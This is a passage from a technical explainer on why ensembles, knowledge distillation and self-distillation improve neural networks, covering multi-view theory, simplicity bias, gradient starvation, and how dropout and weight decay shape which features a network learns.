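For ten networks, this chance is 1 in 512. If one network with the right feature is enough to make the average right, the ensemble's expected error is μ/2 times this chance, or μ/2^L. That gives 0.5μ for one network, 0.25μ for two and about 0.001μ for ten.

One network that has learned v₂ can be enough for the averaged output to classify an example without v₁ correctly, but the margin may be small. If only one of ten networks has learned v₂, the average output for class 1 on such an example is 0.1. The trace of class 2 in the same example adds about 0.05 to the average output for class 2, since about half of the networks respond to it. The proof avoids such small margins by making the traces in single-view examples very weak.

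### How soft labels teach the missing feature

Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher, which is another network or an ensemble. These probabilities, called soft labels, contain more information than the true, or hard, labels. For a photograph of a car, the hard label is "car", while the soft label might be 90 per cent car and 10 per cent cat.

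In the toy dataset, an example of class 1 can have both of its own features and a trace of v₃. The ensemble contains networks that respond to each of the four features, so its outputs for the two classes are in the ratio 2 to 0.1. A student that has learned v₄ but not v₃ gives 2 to 0. Its answer is right, so it would learn almost nothing more from the hard label. But its output doesn't match the soft label. The student can match soft labels across many such examples only by learning v₃, so it learns a feature of class 2 from examples of class 1.

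Microsoft Research explains this with the example of a car whose headlights look like a cat's eyes. A student network that ignores headlights can still recognise the car from its wheels, but it cannot predict from the wheels that this car is 10 per cent like a cat.

In self-distillation, the teacher is a single network of the same design. For their theorem, Allen-Zhu and Li train networks F and G from different seeds, then continue training F to match G's outputs. F keeps its own features and adds those of G. For any given class, F and G learn the same feature half of the time, so half of the original errors remain, leaving an error of 0.25μ. Allen-Zhu and Li describe this as an ensemble of two networks distilled into one of them. The theorem also assumes that the two features of each class are about equally strong in the multi-view examples.

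### What the proof leaves out

The proof applies when the number of classes, k, is "sufficiently large", which can mean far larger than in any real dataset. With the sample values in the main text, the weak feature in a single-view example has a strength of about k^(−0.01). For a hundred classes that is 0.95, so the feature is almost fully present. The appendix allows k^(−0.2), or 0.40, which is closer to a real gap.

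The proof also assumes that single-view examples are rare and that their share, μ, shrinks as k grows. In practice, averaging ten networks raises accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, by 3 to 5 points. If that gain were 0.5μ, single-view photographs would make up 6 to 10 per cent of the data.

The competition between features depends on the curved part of the activation function, which an ordinary ReLU lacks. With a ReLU, every active neuron's overlap in the simple growth equation would increase at a steady rate regardless of its size, so a small lead would not grow. Similar competition could still happen in a deep network, because the gradient for one layer is multiplied by the weights of later layers, which are also growing. The two-layer proof doesn't cover that case.

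Most later theory builds on this model of the data. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) applies it to training on images altered to cause errors, with 60 per cent of examples multi-view instead of 80. *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (2025) adapts the proof to data augmentation. Both papers show that the model is useful for proofs, but they rely on the same assumptions about real images.

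### Ensembles and distillation on CIFAR

Allen-Zhu and Li took six ResNet designs of various depths and widths and trained ten networks of each, with different seeds, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. All reached nearly 100 per cent training accuracy. They also trained the sum of ten networks as one large network with a single loss. They then distilled the ensemble into a single network and trained another network by self-distillation.

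They did the same with fixed-feature models, in which training can only change how the model combines features set at the start. The table gives test accuracies in per cent for some of their models. In a name such as ResNet-28-10, the first number is the depth and the second is the width.

| Model and data | Single | Average of ten | Sum trained directly | Distilled from ensemble | Self-distilled |
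|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 93.65 | 94.97 | 93.12 | 94.59 | 94.21 |
| ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 96.70 | 97.20 | 96.46* | 97.22 | 97.13 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 71.66 | 76.85 | 68.88 | 73.74 | 73.14 |
| ResNet-28-2, CIFAR-100 | 76.38 | 81.13 | 73.18 | 79.03 | 78.12 |
| ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 81.51 | 84.69 | 81.83* | 83.81 | 83.56 |
| Fixed-feature ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 66.68 | 70.54 | 72.86 | 66.01 | 62.91 |
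| Fixed-feature ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 31.90 | 38.32 | 41.47 | 31.38 | 27.64 |

(* Only four networks fitted in memory. The single figure is the mean of ten runs for the trained networks and the best of ten for the fixed-feature models.)

Ten ResNet-28-2 networks trained separately and then averaged score 81.13 per cent on CIFAR-100, while the same ten summed and trained together score 73.18. Multi-view theory can explain why joint training doesn't help. The networks share one loss, so once any of them has learned a feature that classifies an example, the gradient from that example fades for all of them. When networks are trained separately, each has to learn such a feature itself. But the theory doesn't explain why the jointly trained sum scores 3 points lower than a single network.

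The distillation results fit the theorems less closely. According to the theorems, distillation should recover almost all of the ensemble's gain and self-distillation about half of it. On CIFAR-100, distillation recovered between 40 and 84 per cent of the gain, depending on the network, and self-distillation between 29 and 70 per cent. For almost every design, self-distillation recovered at least two-thirds as much as distillation from ten networks, and for ResNet-34-2 it recovered 93 per cent as much.

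A version of the theory with more features per class could fit this result. Suppose each network learns a share f of the features at random, so its errors are proportional to 1 − f. Two networks together miss a share (1 − f)², so self-distillation should recover a share f of the ensemble's gain. A recovery of 70 per cent would then mean each network learns 70 per cent of the features. But no one has measured f independently, so one could choose a value of f to fit almost any result.

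Allen-Zhu and Li also distilled the ensemble into ten students with different seeds and averaged the students. If each student had learned all the features, averaging them should add nothing. On CIFAR-100 it added 0.7 to 2.1 points, a quarter to a half of the gain from averaging the original networks. In half of the designs, the students' average scored slightly higher than the ensemble that taught them. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the students have learned most of the ensemble's features and vary less than the original networks. The figures support this, but also show that the students still differ.

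### The contrast with fixed features

An older explanation of ensembles is that each network brings additional features. It comes from the theory of very wide networks, whose weights barely move during training. The output of such a network is approximately

f(W, x) ≈ f(W₀, x) + ⟨W − W₀, ∇f(W₀, x)⟩

where W₀ is the initialisation and ∇f(W₀, x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, taken at W₀. The gradient is a long list of numbers computed from the input x, and it doesn't change during training. Researchers call these numbers neural tangent kernel features. Here, "feature" means a fixed calculation on the input, not a property such as wheels. Training only decides how much weight each number gets.

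Ten such models each have a different set of features. Averaging their outputs raises accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 66.68 to 70.54 per cent. Training their sum as a single model raises it to 72.86 per cent, because training then fits the weights of all the features together. Distillation fails because the student has only its own features and cannot compute those of the other nine models.

In ordinary networks, by contrast, distillation helps, while training the sum of the networks mostly doesn't. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that any one of the networks could have learned the features of the whole ensemble, but fitting the hard labels didn't require them.

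This is the best evidence for their general view, because one explanation accounts for two largely unrelated differences. The contrast is less clear for self-distillation. It lowered the accuracy of the fixed-feature models in the table, but it raised the accuracy of three of the nine fixed-feature models tested on CIFAR-10, even compared with the best of ten single runs.

### Signs of several views in real images

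The accuracy figures don't show which features the networks use. To look for separate views more directly, Allen-Zhu and Li made heat maps showing which parts of car photographs ten ResNet-34 networks relied on. The maps highlighted different parts of the same car for different networks, as the theory predicts, but they cover only a handful of photographs and have the usual limits of attribution maps.

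In another experiment, they cut a trained ResNet after its first or second block of layers and used the activations at the cut as input for new networks. These activations come in channels, each the output of one learned filter across the image. They trained some of the new networks on all the channels and others on only a half, a quarter or an eighth of them.

For ResNet-28-2 cut after the second block, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 76.1 per cent with all 64 channels to 69.2 per cent with 8. An ensemble of eight networks, each trained on a different group of 8 channels, scored 78.2 per cent, close to the 79.6 per cent of an ensemble whose members all had 64 channels. For many images, any small group of channels therefore contains enough evidence for the right label, and an ensemble can combine the evidence from different groups.

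This shows redundancy in what a trained network computes, which is not quite the same as the image having several features, because every channel could contain a mixture of wheels, headlights and windows. The result also depends on how the channels were reduced. When Allen-Zhu and Li averaged every eight channels into one instead of splitting them up, the ensemble's accuracy fell to 72.9 per cent. Their claim that ensemble accuracy hardly changes when the input shrinks holds for the narrower networks only when the channels are split.

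They also looked for data without multiple views, on which an ensemble should not help. They drew inputs at random from a Gaussian or a mixture of Gaussians and used another network to label them. They varied the labelling network, the share of wrong labels and the gap between classes, and compared the best of ten networks with an ensemble that averaged all ten. The ensemble was almost never clearly better than the best single network, and was often worse.

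The best of ten networks is a strict comparison for an ensemble, but the ensemble also lost most of its advantage over their mean score. In one case with a mixture of Gaussians, ten small residual networks had a mean score of 64.4 per cent and a best score of 67.7, while their ensemble scored 64.7. So different seeds and a non-convex loss are not enough for an ensemble to help, and the structure of the data matters too. The relevant structure may be multi-view, but Gaussian vectors differ from photographs in many other ways.

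Allen-Zhu and Li use these results to argue against a simpler explanation, that each network's output is the truth plus random error and averaging cancels the errors. They point out that single ResNets vary very little in accuracy (a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.4 points on CIFAR-100), yet combining them improves accuracy a great deal. But networks with stable accuracy can still make random errors on individual examples, as the calculation for the ImageNet copies showed. Microsoft Research adds that averaging 100 networks is typically no better than averaging ten, but this is also weak evidence, because averaging ten independent errors already removes 90 per cent of their variance. The success of distillation is a better argument, because random errors in a teacher's outputs would not explain why a student learns more from those outputs than from the true labels.

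No test yet changes a known feature and measures the network's response. *Minimal Sufficient Views* (2024) notes that Allen-Zhu and Li give no way to estimate which views a particular network uses on a particular input. It proposes a method for finding several sets of evidence in an image, each sufficient for a network's prediction. However, these sets are defined separately for each image and network, so they don't correspond directly to the shared features in the theory.

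### The dispute over self-distillation

Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Self-Distillation*, tested what happens when each student becomes the teacher of the next. If every student keeps its teacher's features and adds some of its own, accuracy should rise with each round. They trained two image networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-16, for three rounds on CIFAR-10, with and without strong data augmentation, and with three ways of weighting the true labels against the teacher's outputs. They ran each of the twelve settings three times.

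The first round of self-distillation raised the mean accuracy in eleven of the twelve settings, by at most 0.3 points. The second raised it further in only three, and accuracy rose in every round in only two. Pham and colleagues conclude that the multi-view hypothesis may not be enough to explain self-distillation. Allen-Zhu and Li had also found that repeating self-distillation adds very little.

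The theory allows for small later gains. In the two-feature version, the error falls from 0.5μ to 0.25μ and then to 0.125μ, so each round should add half as much as the one before. After a first gain of 0.25 points, the second would be about 0.12, which is no larger than the variation between runs in many of these settings. Without augmentation, however, accuracy fell in the second round in all six settings, which is harder to explain. One ResNet-18 student fell from 95.80 to 95.58 per cent, almost exactly the first teacher's accuracy, but a student that had learned all of its teacher's features should not lose the whole gain.

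They also found that averaging networks trained independently on the true labels worked better than averaging the networks from successive rounds. This agrees with the theory, since we should expect it if students copy their teachers' features and so have fewer of their own to contribute.

Pham and colleagues propose that self-distillation works because it leads to flatter minima, where the loss rises only slowly as the weights change. They measured the curvature of the loss with the Hessian, its matrix of second derivatives. On CIFAR-10, students from the first round reached flatter minima than their teachers, and later rounds made little difference.

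Their own figures weaken this explanation. Teachers trained with data augmentation had sharper minima than those trained without it but were about 1.6 to 1.8 points more accurate. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, the first student was more accurate than its teacher (95.94 against 95.23 per cent), though its minimum was slightly sharper. The second student had by far the flattest minimum but was less accurate than the first. Flatness could also be a side effect of learning more features, so both explanations could be true.

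Results from later studies differ on how much repeated rounds can add. *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation* (2024) shows in theory that several rounds can outperform one by a large factor. It also cites further gains from repeated rounds for DenseNets on both CIFAR datasets, which contrasts with the results of Pham and colleagues.

The most serious challenge comes from models in which self-distillation has no features to combine. *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (2026) proves that self-distillation can improve ridge regression, which is linear regression with an L2 penalty. It also shows that repeated rounds don't make the predictions worse if each round uses the best mix of labels and predictions. As in the two-feature model with an L2 penalty, the seed has no effect on the solution. Teacher and student use the same fixed features, so the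 gain must come from something else, such as a change in the effective strength of the penalty. *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (2025) analyses repeated self-distillation in a linear classifier trained on Gaussian data with some wrong labels. This data doesn't have multiple views either.

Given these proofs, a rise in accuracy after self-distillation is not by itself evidence that a network has learned a feature it had missed, though the proofs don't rule out that deep networks gain features this way.

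## Why separate runs often choose the same easy feature

In multi-view theory, the seed determines which feature a network learns because the features of a class are about equally strong. When they aren't, the seed matters much less. Suppose each class has 100 neurons whose overlaps with the features are independent and Gaussian at the start, and q = 4. By Allen-Zhu and Li's rule, if one feature is twice as strong as the other, the network learns the weaker one in about 7 per cent of runs. If one is four times as strong, that falls to about 0.2 per cent.

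Some features also require more complicated calculations than others. Recognising the outline of a husky, for example, is more complicated than checking whether a photograph is mostly white. Trained networks tend to rely on the easiest predictive feature and ignore harder ones. Researchers call this simplicity bias.

### Measuring how simple a feature is

Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces that a boundary between the classes needs to reach the best possible accuracy using only that feature. A feature that needs fewer pieces is simpler.

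The artificial data use features that are single numbers. A "linear" feature lies between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so one cut at zero separates the classes. A "slab" feature has bands of values that alternate between the classes, so five bands need four cuts and seven bands need six. One dataset has a linear feature and 49 five-slab features, each of which predicts the label perfectly. A random rotation mixes the features so that no single input number corresponds to one feature.

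The image version joins a handwritten digit from MNIST to a photograph from CIFAR-10. Each image in one class pairs a zero with a car, and each image in the other pairs a one with a truck. Nobody has counted the linear pieces for either half, so the digit is called "simpler" only by analogy with the slabs.

Shah and colleagues then randomised the features and scored how well the networks still separated the classes, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Randomising the simplest feature lowered the score to about 0.5, while randomising all the others left it at 1.00 and hardly changed the raw outputs. They found this in fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on the slab data, and in four standard image networks on the joined images.

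The networks could learn the harder features. GoogLeNet, one of the four image networks, reached 95.4 per cent accuracy when given only the photographs, and networks trained on slabs without the linear feature reached 100 per cent. Even when the data contained one linear feature and 249 slabs, the networks used only the linear one.

Shah and colleagues prove the result for a small case, a network with one hidden layer trained on data with one linear feature, one three-slab feature and many inputs of pure noise. Training makes the weights on the linear feature large, while the weights on the three-slab feature stay close to their random starting values.

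Networks can rely on the easy feature even when it is less accurate. In another dataset, the linear feature is close to zero in 10 per cent of the examples and carries no information about their labels. A network that uses only this feature can be at most 95 per cent accurate, while each of the 49 seven-slab features predicts every label correctly. Shah and colleagues trained six fully connected networks with 180 combinations of training settings and kept the best result for each. Test accuracy was between 94.0 and 94.9 per cent, and it fell to about 50 per cent when they randomised the linear feature. Training accuracy was between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent, so the networks had memorised many of the uninformative examples instead of learning a slab feature.

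### Equal and unequal simplicity

What this means for random seeds shows most clearly in two experiments with ensembles.

| | All features equally simple | One feature simpler but noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Five-slab features, all fully predictive | One linear feature, right at most 75% of the time, and fully predictive seven-slab features |
| What different seeds learned | Different slabs | The linear feature every time |
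| Accuracy of one network | About 75% | About 75% |
| Effect of averaging ten networks | Accuracy rises by about 20% | No change |

The single networks in the two experiments score the same for different reasons. With equal features, the training set was small and each network overfitted, so averaging the networks removed many of the errors. With unequal features, the linear value was uninformative in half of the examples, and a network that uses only that feature and guesses on those examples is right 75 per cent of the time. Every network had reached this limit, and all of them were wrong on the same examples, so averaging did not remove the errors.

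The two datasets differ in noise as well as in simplicity, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. But the networks also relied only on the linear feature when it had no noise, so simplicity alone is enough to make networks trained from different seeds rely on the same feature. In that case, an ensemble of them would score perfectly on in-distribution data but fail completely wherever the linear feature stopped predicting the label.

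A new seed can therefore change the order in which a network learns features only when the features are similarly difficult. Shah and colleagues also tried two standard ways of drawing the initial weights and scaled those weights by factors from 0.1 to 10, with no effect.

Starting weights that already contain a harder feature can affect which features the final network uses. Shah and colleagues trained a network on slabs alone, blended its weights with random ones, and continued training on data that included a linear feature. When at least half of the blend was random, the final network used only the linear feature. With less randomness, it still used the slabs, but considerably less than before. Even the network trained on slabs, with no random weights blended in, began to use the linear feature.

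That experiment imitates pretraining on a small scale, and it suggests that pretraining can weaken the bias without removing it. The bias seems to have remained in McCoy and colleagues' 100 pretrained copies of BERT, which all failed on passive sentences that break the word-overlap rule.

### Gradient starvation

In multi-view theory, a learned feature stops others from being learned because its examples no longer produce much gradient. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, work out what happens when one feature is stronger than another. They use the approximation for very wide networks, in which the outputs ŷ are a linear function of the weights θ. With labels y of 1 or −1 and ordinary weight decay, the loss is

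L = Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢŷᵢ)) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

They then split the network's fixed table of gradients into separate directions, the "features" of this analysis. Feature j has a strength sⱼ, and a matrix U records how much of each feature every example contains. The network's response to the feature, zⱼ, adds up its outputs on the examples, weighted by those amounts. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger lowers the final response to feature 2:

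dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0

Pezeshki and colleagues prove that this happens when the two features overlap slightly in the examples and feature 1 is the stronger.

The reason lies in αᵢ = 1 − pᵢ, the size of the gradient from example i, where pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to its right label. In an equivalent form of the training problem, the α values change as

dα/dt = η [log((1 − α)/α) − (1/λ) α U S² Uᵀ]

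where η is the learning rate and S is a diagonal matrix of the strengths. The matrix U S² Uᵀ links the examples to each other. As the network learns a strong feature, α falls for every example that contains it, including those from which it could have learned a weaker one.

Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the logits, which are the raw outputs before the network turns them into probabilities. The new term is (λ/2)‖ŷ‖². The matrix then cancels, leaving

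dα/dt = η [log((1 − α)/α) − α/λ]

so each example's α no longer depends on the others. With λ = 0.1, the best output for every example is about 1.63 in the right direction, a probability of 84 per cent.

Suppose a network classifies images by a colour that is vivid in some and faint in others. Without the penalty, it can increase its weights on colour until it classifies even the faint images confidently. The penalty prevents this because weights that large would produce heavily penalised outputs on the vivid images. The outputs on the faint images therefore stay below their optimum and keep producing a gradient, from which the network can learn another feature, such as shape.

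A penalty on outputs can help only if the features differ in strength in some examples. In the two-feature model at the start, every exact fit gives the same outputs on the training data, so the penalty is the same for all of them.

Pezeshki and colleagues tested the penalty on networks trained to tell coloured digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so a network that used only shape could be right at most 75 per cent of the time. Colour matched the label in 80 to 90 per cent of the training images but only 10 per cent of the test images. With ordinary training, the network classified 23.7 per cent of the test images correctly. With the penalty it classified 68.4 per cent correctly, compared with 73.0 per cent for a network trained on grey digits.

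The penalised network had still learned colour. With the digits removed and only the misleading colours left, it scored 9.4 per cent, the same as the ordinary network. But it had also learned shape and was less confident about colour, so shape could outweigh colour when both were present.

However, the researchers chose the penalty's settings using the test images, which they note isn't possible in general. These settings lowered training accuracy from 91.1 to 70.0 per cent, below what colour alone would give, so someone who tuned the penalty on in-distribution data would probably have rejected them.

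They also trained networks to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men make up only 0.85 per cent of the training images. They used a variant of the penalty that pulls the outputs towards a chosen value instead of zero and has four settings to tune. It raised accuracy on the worst group from 40.4 to 83.2 per cent and lowered average accuracy from 94.6 to 91.6 per cent. A method that used group labels reached 87.8 per cent on the worst group.

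### Which cues networks prefer

If seeds rarely change the order of difficulty, experiments should be able to find that order. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on pictures of simple shapes in which colour, size, shape and orientation always changed together, so any one of the four was enough to predict the label. They then tested the networks on pictures in which the cues pointed to different labels, to see which cue determined their answers.

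A fully connected network, a small ResNet and a vision transformer, each trained from ten initialisations, all relied mainly on colour. The ResNet also used size, shape and orientation to some extent, in that order. The other two used only colour, so their results don't give an order for the other three features.

On photographs of faces, the networks favoured ethnicity, then gender, then age, and this order stayed the same across runs. But the three cues together didn't explain the networks' perfect accuracy on images like those in training, so the networks must also have used an unlabelled feature.

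Scimeca and colleagues estimated the complexity of each cue by the size of the smallest ResNet that could memorise its labels. That network had about 1,200 weights for colour, 4,600 for size, 17,600 for shape and more than 273,000 for orientation. The ranking matches the ResNet's preferences, but the match is partly circular because they used the same kind of network to measure both.

One proposed explanation is that solutions based on simple cues take up more of the space of possible weights, so a random start is more likely to lead to one. To test this, researchers took networks that relied on one cue, added random changes to the weights, and retrained them on the ambiguous images. Networks that used colour returned to it even after large changes, while those that used another cue moved towards colour as the changes grew.

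Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found that linear probes on untrained image networks could read colour best, then shape, then texture. When they trained networks on images whose colour and shape both predicted the label, probes could read colour almost perfectly but shape much less well, in some layers less well than before training. Shape had the same advantage over texture. If a network's design makes colour easy to read with any random starting weights, starting from different ones won't make another cue easier.

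The ranking differs between datasets. Hermann and Lampinen note that networks trained on ImageNet usually classify by texture rather than shape, the reverse of what they found on their artificial images. They also found that easy features produce more similar activations across runs than hard ones.

Besides the number of linear pieces, a feature's size affects how easy it is to learn. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate how well a feature predicts the label from how "available" it is, meaning how easily a network can extract it. They made two features with equally simple boundaries and multiplied one by a larger number. Networks relied more on the larger feature, and if it was large enough, they did so even when it was less predictive. In images, a ResNet-18 relied more on the colour of a large circle than on that of a small square,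 even when the square's colour predicted the label better.

Those features would be tied under Shah and colleagues' definition, so real ties, where the seed determines which feature the network learns, may be rarer than the slab experiments suggest. Hermann and colleagues also found that the bias grew with depth and that linear models were relatively free of it. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the measure of availability rises with a feature's correlation with the label, so availability and predictiveness are hard to separate in practice. The measure can also miss a shortcut that the network learns later than the others.

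### Harder features that the output barely uses

A network may represent a feature without using it in its output. In *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to distinguish coloured images of the digits 1 and 5. Of the 32 neurons in its last hidden layer, 26 followed colour closely and 4 followed shape. The network's accuracy was 99.9 per cent on in-distribution images and 59.1 per cent on digits with random colours.

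Some researchers argue that the final layer relies on an easy feature, such as colour, because the network has made so many copies of it. With enough training, gradient descent tends towards the classifier with the largest margin, which keeps the closest examples as far as possible from the decision boundary. Suppose two features are equally useful, but the first appears in d neurons and the second in only one. The largest-margin classifier gives each of the d + 1 neurons the same weight, 2/(d + 1). If d = 5, the first feature has a total weight of 5/3 and the second has 1/3.

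This account is milder than that of Shah and colleagues, whose networks showed no reliance on the harder features, but the two are compatible. Addepalli and colleagues also cite earlier work that found simplicity bias in networks that started from pretrained weights able to capture complex features. In such networks, the harder feature may already be present and only need more weight in the final layer.

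### When the bias helps, and what can change it

Simplicity bias is also one of the main explanations for why networks work on new data. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) explains this using K, the length in bits of the shortest description of a function. The number of functions with a given K grows roughly as 2^K, so almost all functions that fit a training set are very complex, and most of those would fail on new examples. The paper argues that networks favour a function in proportion to 2^(−K), which can cancel this growth. It describes simplicity bias as one of several useful biases, and adds that too strong a bias would make complex functions hard to find.

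Pezeshki and colleagues similarly argue that starvation, the failure to learn weaker features, can protect a network from overfitting if the strongest feature also works on the test data. The bias does harm when the easy feature is spurious or, like the noisy linear feature, less accurate than a harder one.

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked which tasks the simplicity bias suits. They used a program to design the activation function. An outer loop adjusted the function's shape, while an inner loop trained networks with that function from new random weights and checked their accuracy on separate data.

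The best new activation functions barely improved on ReLU for classifying ordinary images, and those that started from ReLU ended up close to GELU, a widely used smooth version of it. On 16 tabular datasets, such as electricity records, networks with standard activations generally did worse than decision trees. The new activations closed this gap by making the networks learn more complex functions with sharper jumps.

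Teney and colleagues then used a ten-class version of the joined digits and photographs. A fully connected network with ReLU used only the digits, and it did no better than chance (10 per cent) when only the photograph gave the right answer. An activation function designed for the photographs made the network rely more on them. Shah and colleagues had tried four standard activation functions on their slab data with no effect, so replacing one standard function with another may not be enough.

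Unlike a change of seed, a change of architecture can therefore alter which features a network prefers, so the bias is not a fixed consequence of gradient descent. But to design the function, Teney and colleagues needed validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label, which requires knowing in advance which feature the network should use. The network was also less accurate on the photographs than one trained on them without the competing digits, and after long enough training it went back to relying mainly on the digits.

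## How regularisers change which features are learned

Almost everyone who trains networks uses at least one regulariser, usually to reduce overfitting. A regulariser can also change which features a network learns, and unlike Teney and colleagues' activation function, it doesn't require anyone to choose a feature in advance. Most proofs of this effect concern simplified models in which the researchers chose the features. Experiments on full networks usually measure something less direct than the learned features, such as accuracy.

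### Dropout

At each training step, dropout sets each input or neuron to zero with probability q and multiplies the others by 1/(1 − q), so that each value stays the same on average. It was invented to prevent "co-adaptation", in which a neuron is useful only in combination with particular other neurons.

In the two-feature model, where feature 2 is always 1.1 times feature 1, dropout on the inputs gives an average squared error of

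(w₁ + 1.1w₂ − 1)² + (q/(1 − q)) × (w₁² + 1.21w₂²)

The second term works like an L2 penalty on each feature's contribution to the output instead of on its weight. For dropout with q = 0.5, the best weights are (0.33, 0.30), so each feature contributes 1/3 to the output, regardless of the size of its values. The total output is only 0.67 because the noise also shrinks the weights. The L2 solution (0.45, 0.50) gives slightly more influence to feature 2 because its values are larger.

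Dropout also treats rare features differently from an L2 penalty. Suppose a feature appears in a share f of the examples and should add 1 to the output whenever it appears. With an L2 penalty of strength 0.1, its best weight is f/(f + 0.1), which is 0.91 for a feature in every example and 0.09 for a feature in 1 per cent of them. With a dropout rate of q = 0.1, the best weight is 0.9 in both cases, because dropout penalises the weight only on examples that contain the feature.

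Helmbold and Long (2015), in *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout*, prove a similar result for linear classifiers trained with the logistic loss. If only one weight is non-zero, its dropout penalty never exceeds

Pr(xᵢ ≠ 0) × q × ln 2

however large the weight becomes, whereas L1 and L2 penalties grow without limit. For q = 0.5, the ceiling is 0.35 for a feature in every example and 0.0035 for one in 1 per cent of them. Helmbold and Long connect this with reports that dropout works well for classifying documents, where a rare word can be strong evidence.

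For each regulariser, they also constructed data on which it fails. In one case, a perfect classifier must weight the first feature between 10 and 1,000 times as heavily as the second. An L2 penalty of strength between 0.01 and 1 keeps the first weight too small, and the classifier misclassifies at least a seventh of the data. With dropout at q = 0.5 or less, the classifier makes no errors.

Dropout does worse when the evidence is many weak features that often disagree. In another dataset, one of the n features is right 90 per cent of the time. The other n − 1 are each right only slightly more than half the time, but exactly n/2 of them are right on every example, so their majority vote is always correct. With a weak enough L2 penalty, the classifier learns this vote. With dropout at q = 0.5 and more than 125 features, it is wrong at least 10 per cent of the time.

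This happens because dropout makes the vote unreliable during training. With 126 features, the vote is always 63 to 62. After dropout removes about half of the voting features, the margin averages half a vote with a standard deviation of about 5.6, so the outcome is close to a coin toss. The single good feature, when present, is still right 90 per cent of the time.

Dropout makes a model spread its reliance across features when they agree, as in the two-feature model, because each can replace the other when one is missing. But when many weak features conflict, dropout favours a single strong one.

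Dropout also discourages a network from using combinations of inputs. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (Lengerich, Xing and Caruana, 2021) defines an interaction of order k as an effect that depends on k inputs together and can't be explained by any smaller group. The network can learn from such an effect only when all k inputs are present, so dropping each input with probability q multiplies the effect's strength by (1 − q)^k. At q = 0.5, an interaction between two inputs keeps 25 per cent of its strength and one between four keeps 6 per cent. This offsets the growth in the number of possible interactions as k increases. For example, 25 inputs form 300 pairs and 12,650 groups of four.

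To test this, Lengerich and colleagues trained small networks on pure noise, so any effect the networks learned was spurious. They then approximated each network with decision trees of increasing depth to measure the interactions of each order. Dropout reduced all these effects, especially the higher-order ones.

Removing interactions is harmful when they are real. In another experiment, the researchers added k random numbers to each post in a newsgroup collection and created a new class, which was the correct label whenever all k numbers were above 0.5. The best dropout rate fell from 0.375 for k = 1 to 0.25 for k = 2 and 0.125 for k = 3. On New York bicycle hire data, where the hour and the day of the week interact, the best dropout rate was zero.

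For images, this suggests that dropout on the pixels could strengthen simplicity bias. A network can measure average colour by adding up separate pixels, but recognising a shape requires combinations of pixels. Dropout in a later layer instead penalises combinations of that layer's neurons. If some of those neurons already represent colour and others shape, dropout there could make the network use both.

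However, results for linear models don't carry over directly to deep ones. In *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (Helmbold and Long, 2017), some weights become negative even though the target is the sum of the inputs. Helmbold and Long say this is arguably co-adaptation, which dropout was supposed to prevent. They also show that the dropout penalty in a deep network depends on the labels and can be negative, neither of which happens in the linear classifiers.

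### Weight decay

In the two-feature model, weight decay spreads reliance across both features. With more than one layer, it can instead concentrate reliance on one. Suppose each feature has its own path through two layers, with weights a and b, so that its overall weight is w = ab. For a given w, a² + b² is smallest when a and b are both √|w| in size, which gives a sum of 2|w|. Penalising a² + b² is therefore equivalent to an L1 penalty on w. The exact fit with the smallest penalty becomes (0, 0.91), which uses only feature 2.

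The effect of weight decay depends on how the network is connected. If the layers are fully connected, both features can share a path. With one output, the smallest sum of squared weights needed to produce the vector (w₁, w₂) is then twice the vector's length, and the best exact fit returns to (0.45, 0.50).

With many outputs, the same calculation applies to the singular values of the product of the two weight matrices. Weight decay on two linear layers acts as a penalty on the sum of these singular values. Like any L1 penalty, it tends to make the small ones exactly zero. This lowers the rank of the product, which is the number of input directions the two layers together respond to.

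Yunis found a similar tendency in nonlinear networks. The thesis tracks the effective rank of weight matrices (roughly, the number of directions with substantial strength) in networks for image classification, image generation, speech recognition and language modelling. Effective rank tended to fall during training, and weight decay strengthened this tendency.

A fall in rank doesn't necessarily mean that the network uses fewer features. The weights (0.45, 0.50) and (0, 0.91) both have rank one, but the first combine both features in a single direction, while the second use only one feature. The measurements show that weight decay simplifies what a layer computes, but finding out which features the network has lost would require altering the features and measuring the output.

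Weight decay can also remove a feature just because its values are small. Helmbold and Long analyse a two-layer network trained on two equally common examples, an input x with target 1 and an input of zeros with target 0. If the penalty strength λ is more than half the length of x, the best solution sets every weight to zero and always outputs 0.5. If x is multiplied by a large enough constant, for example by changing its units from metres to millimetres, the best solution has nonzero weights and uses x. They also prove that changing the units doesn't affect how well the best dropout solution fits the data.

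In the pure-noise experiments of Lengerich and colleagues, weight decay had only a modest effect on the interactions the networks learned. Matching the effect of dropout would have required so much weight decay that training became unstable. At strengths above 0.2, the networks learned to give the same output for every input.

### The size of the initial weights

The size of the initial weights can act as a hidden regulariser. Woodworth and colleagues showed this in 2020 with a model called a diagonal linear network. It multiplies each feature xᵢ by a weight

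wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ²

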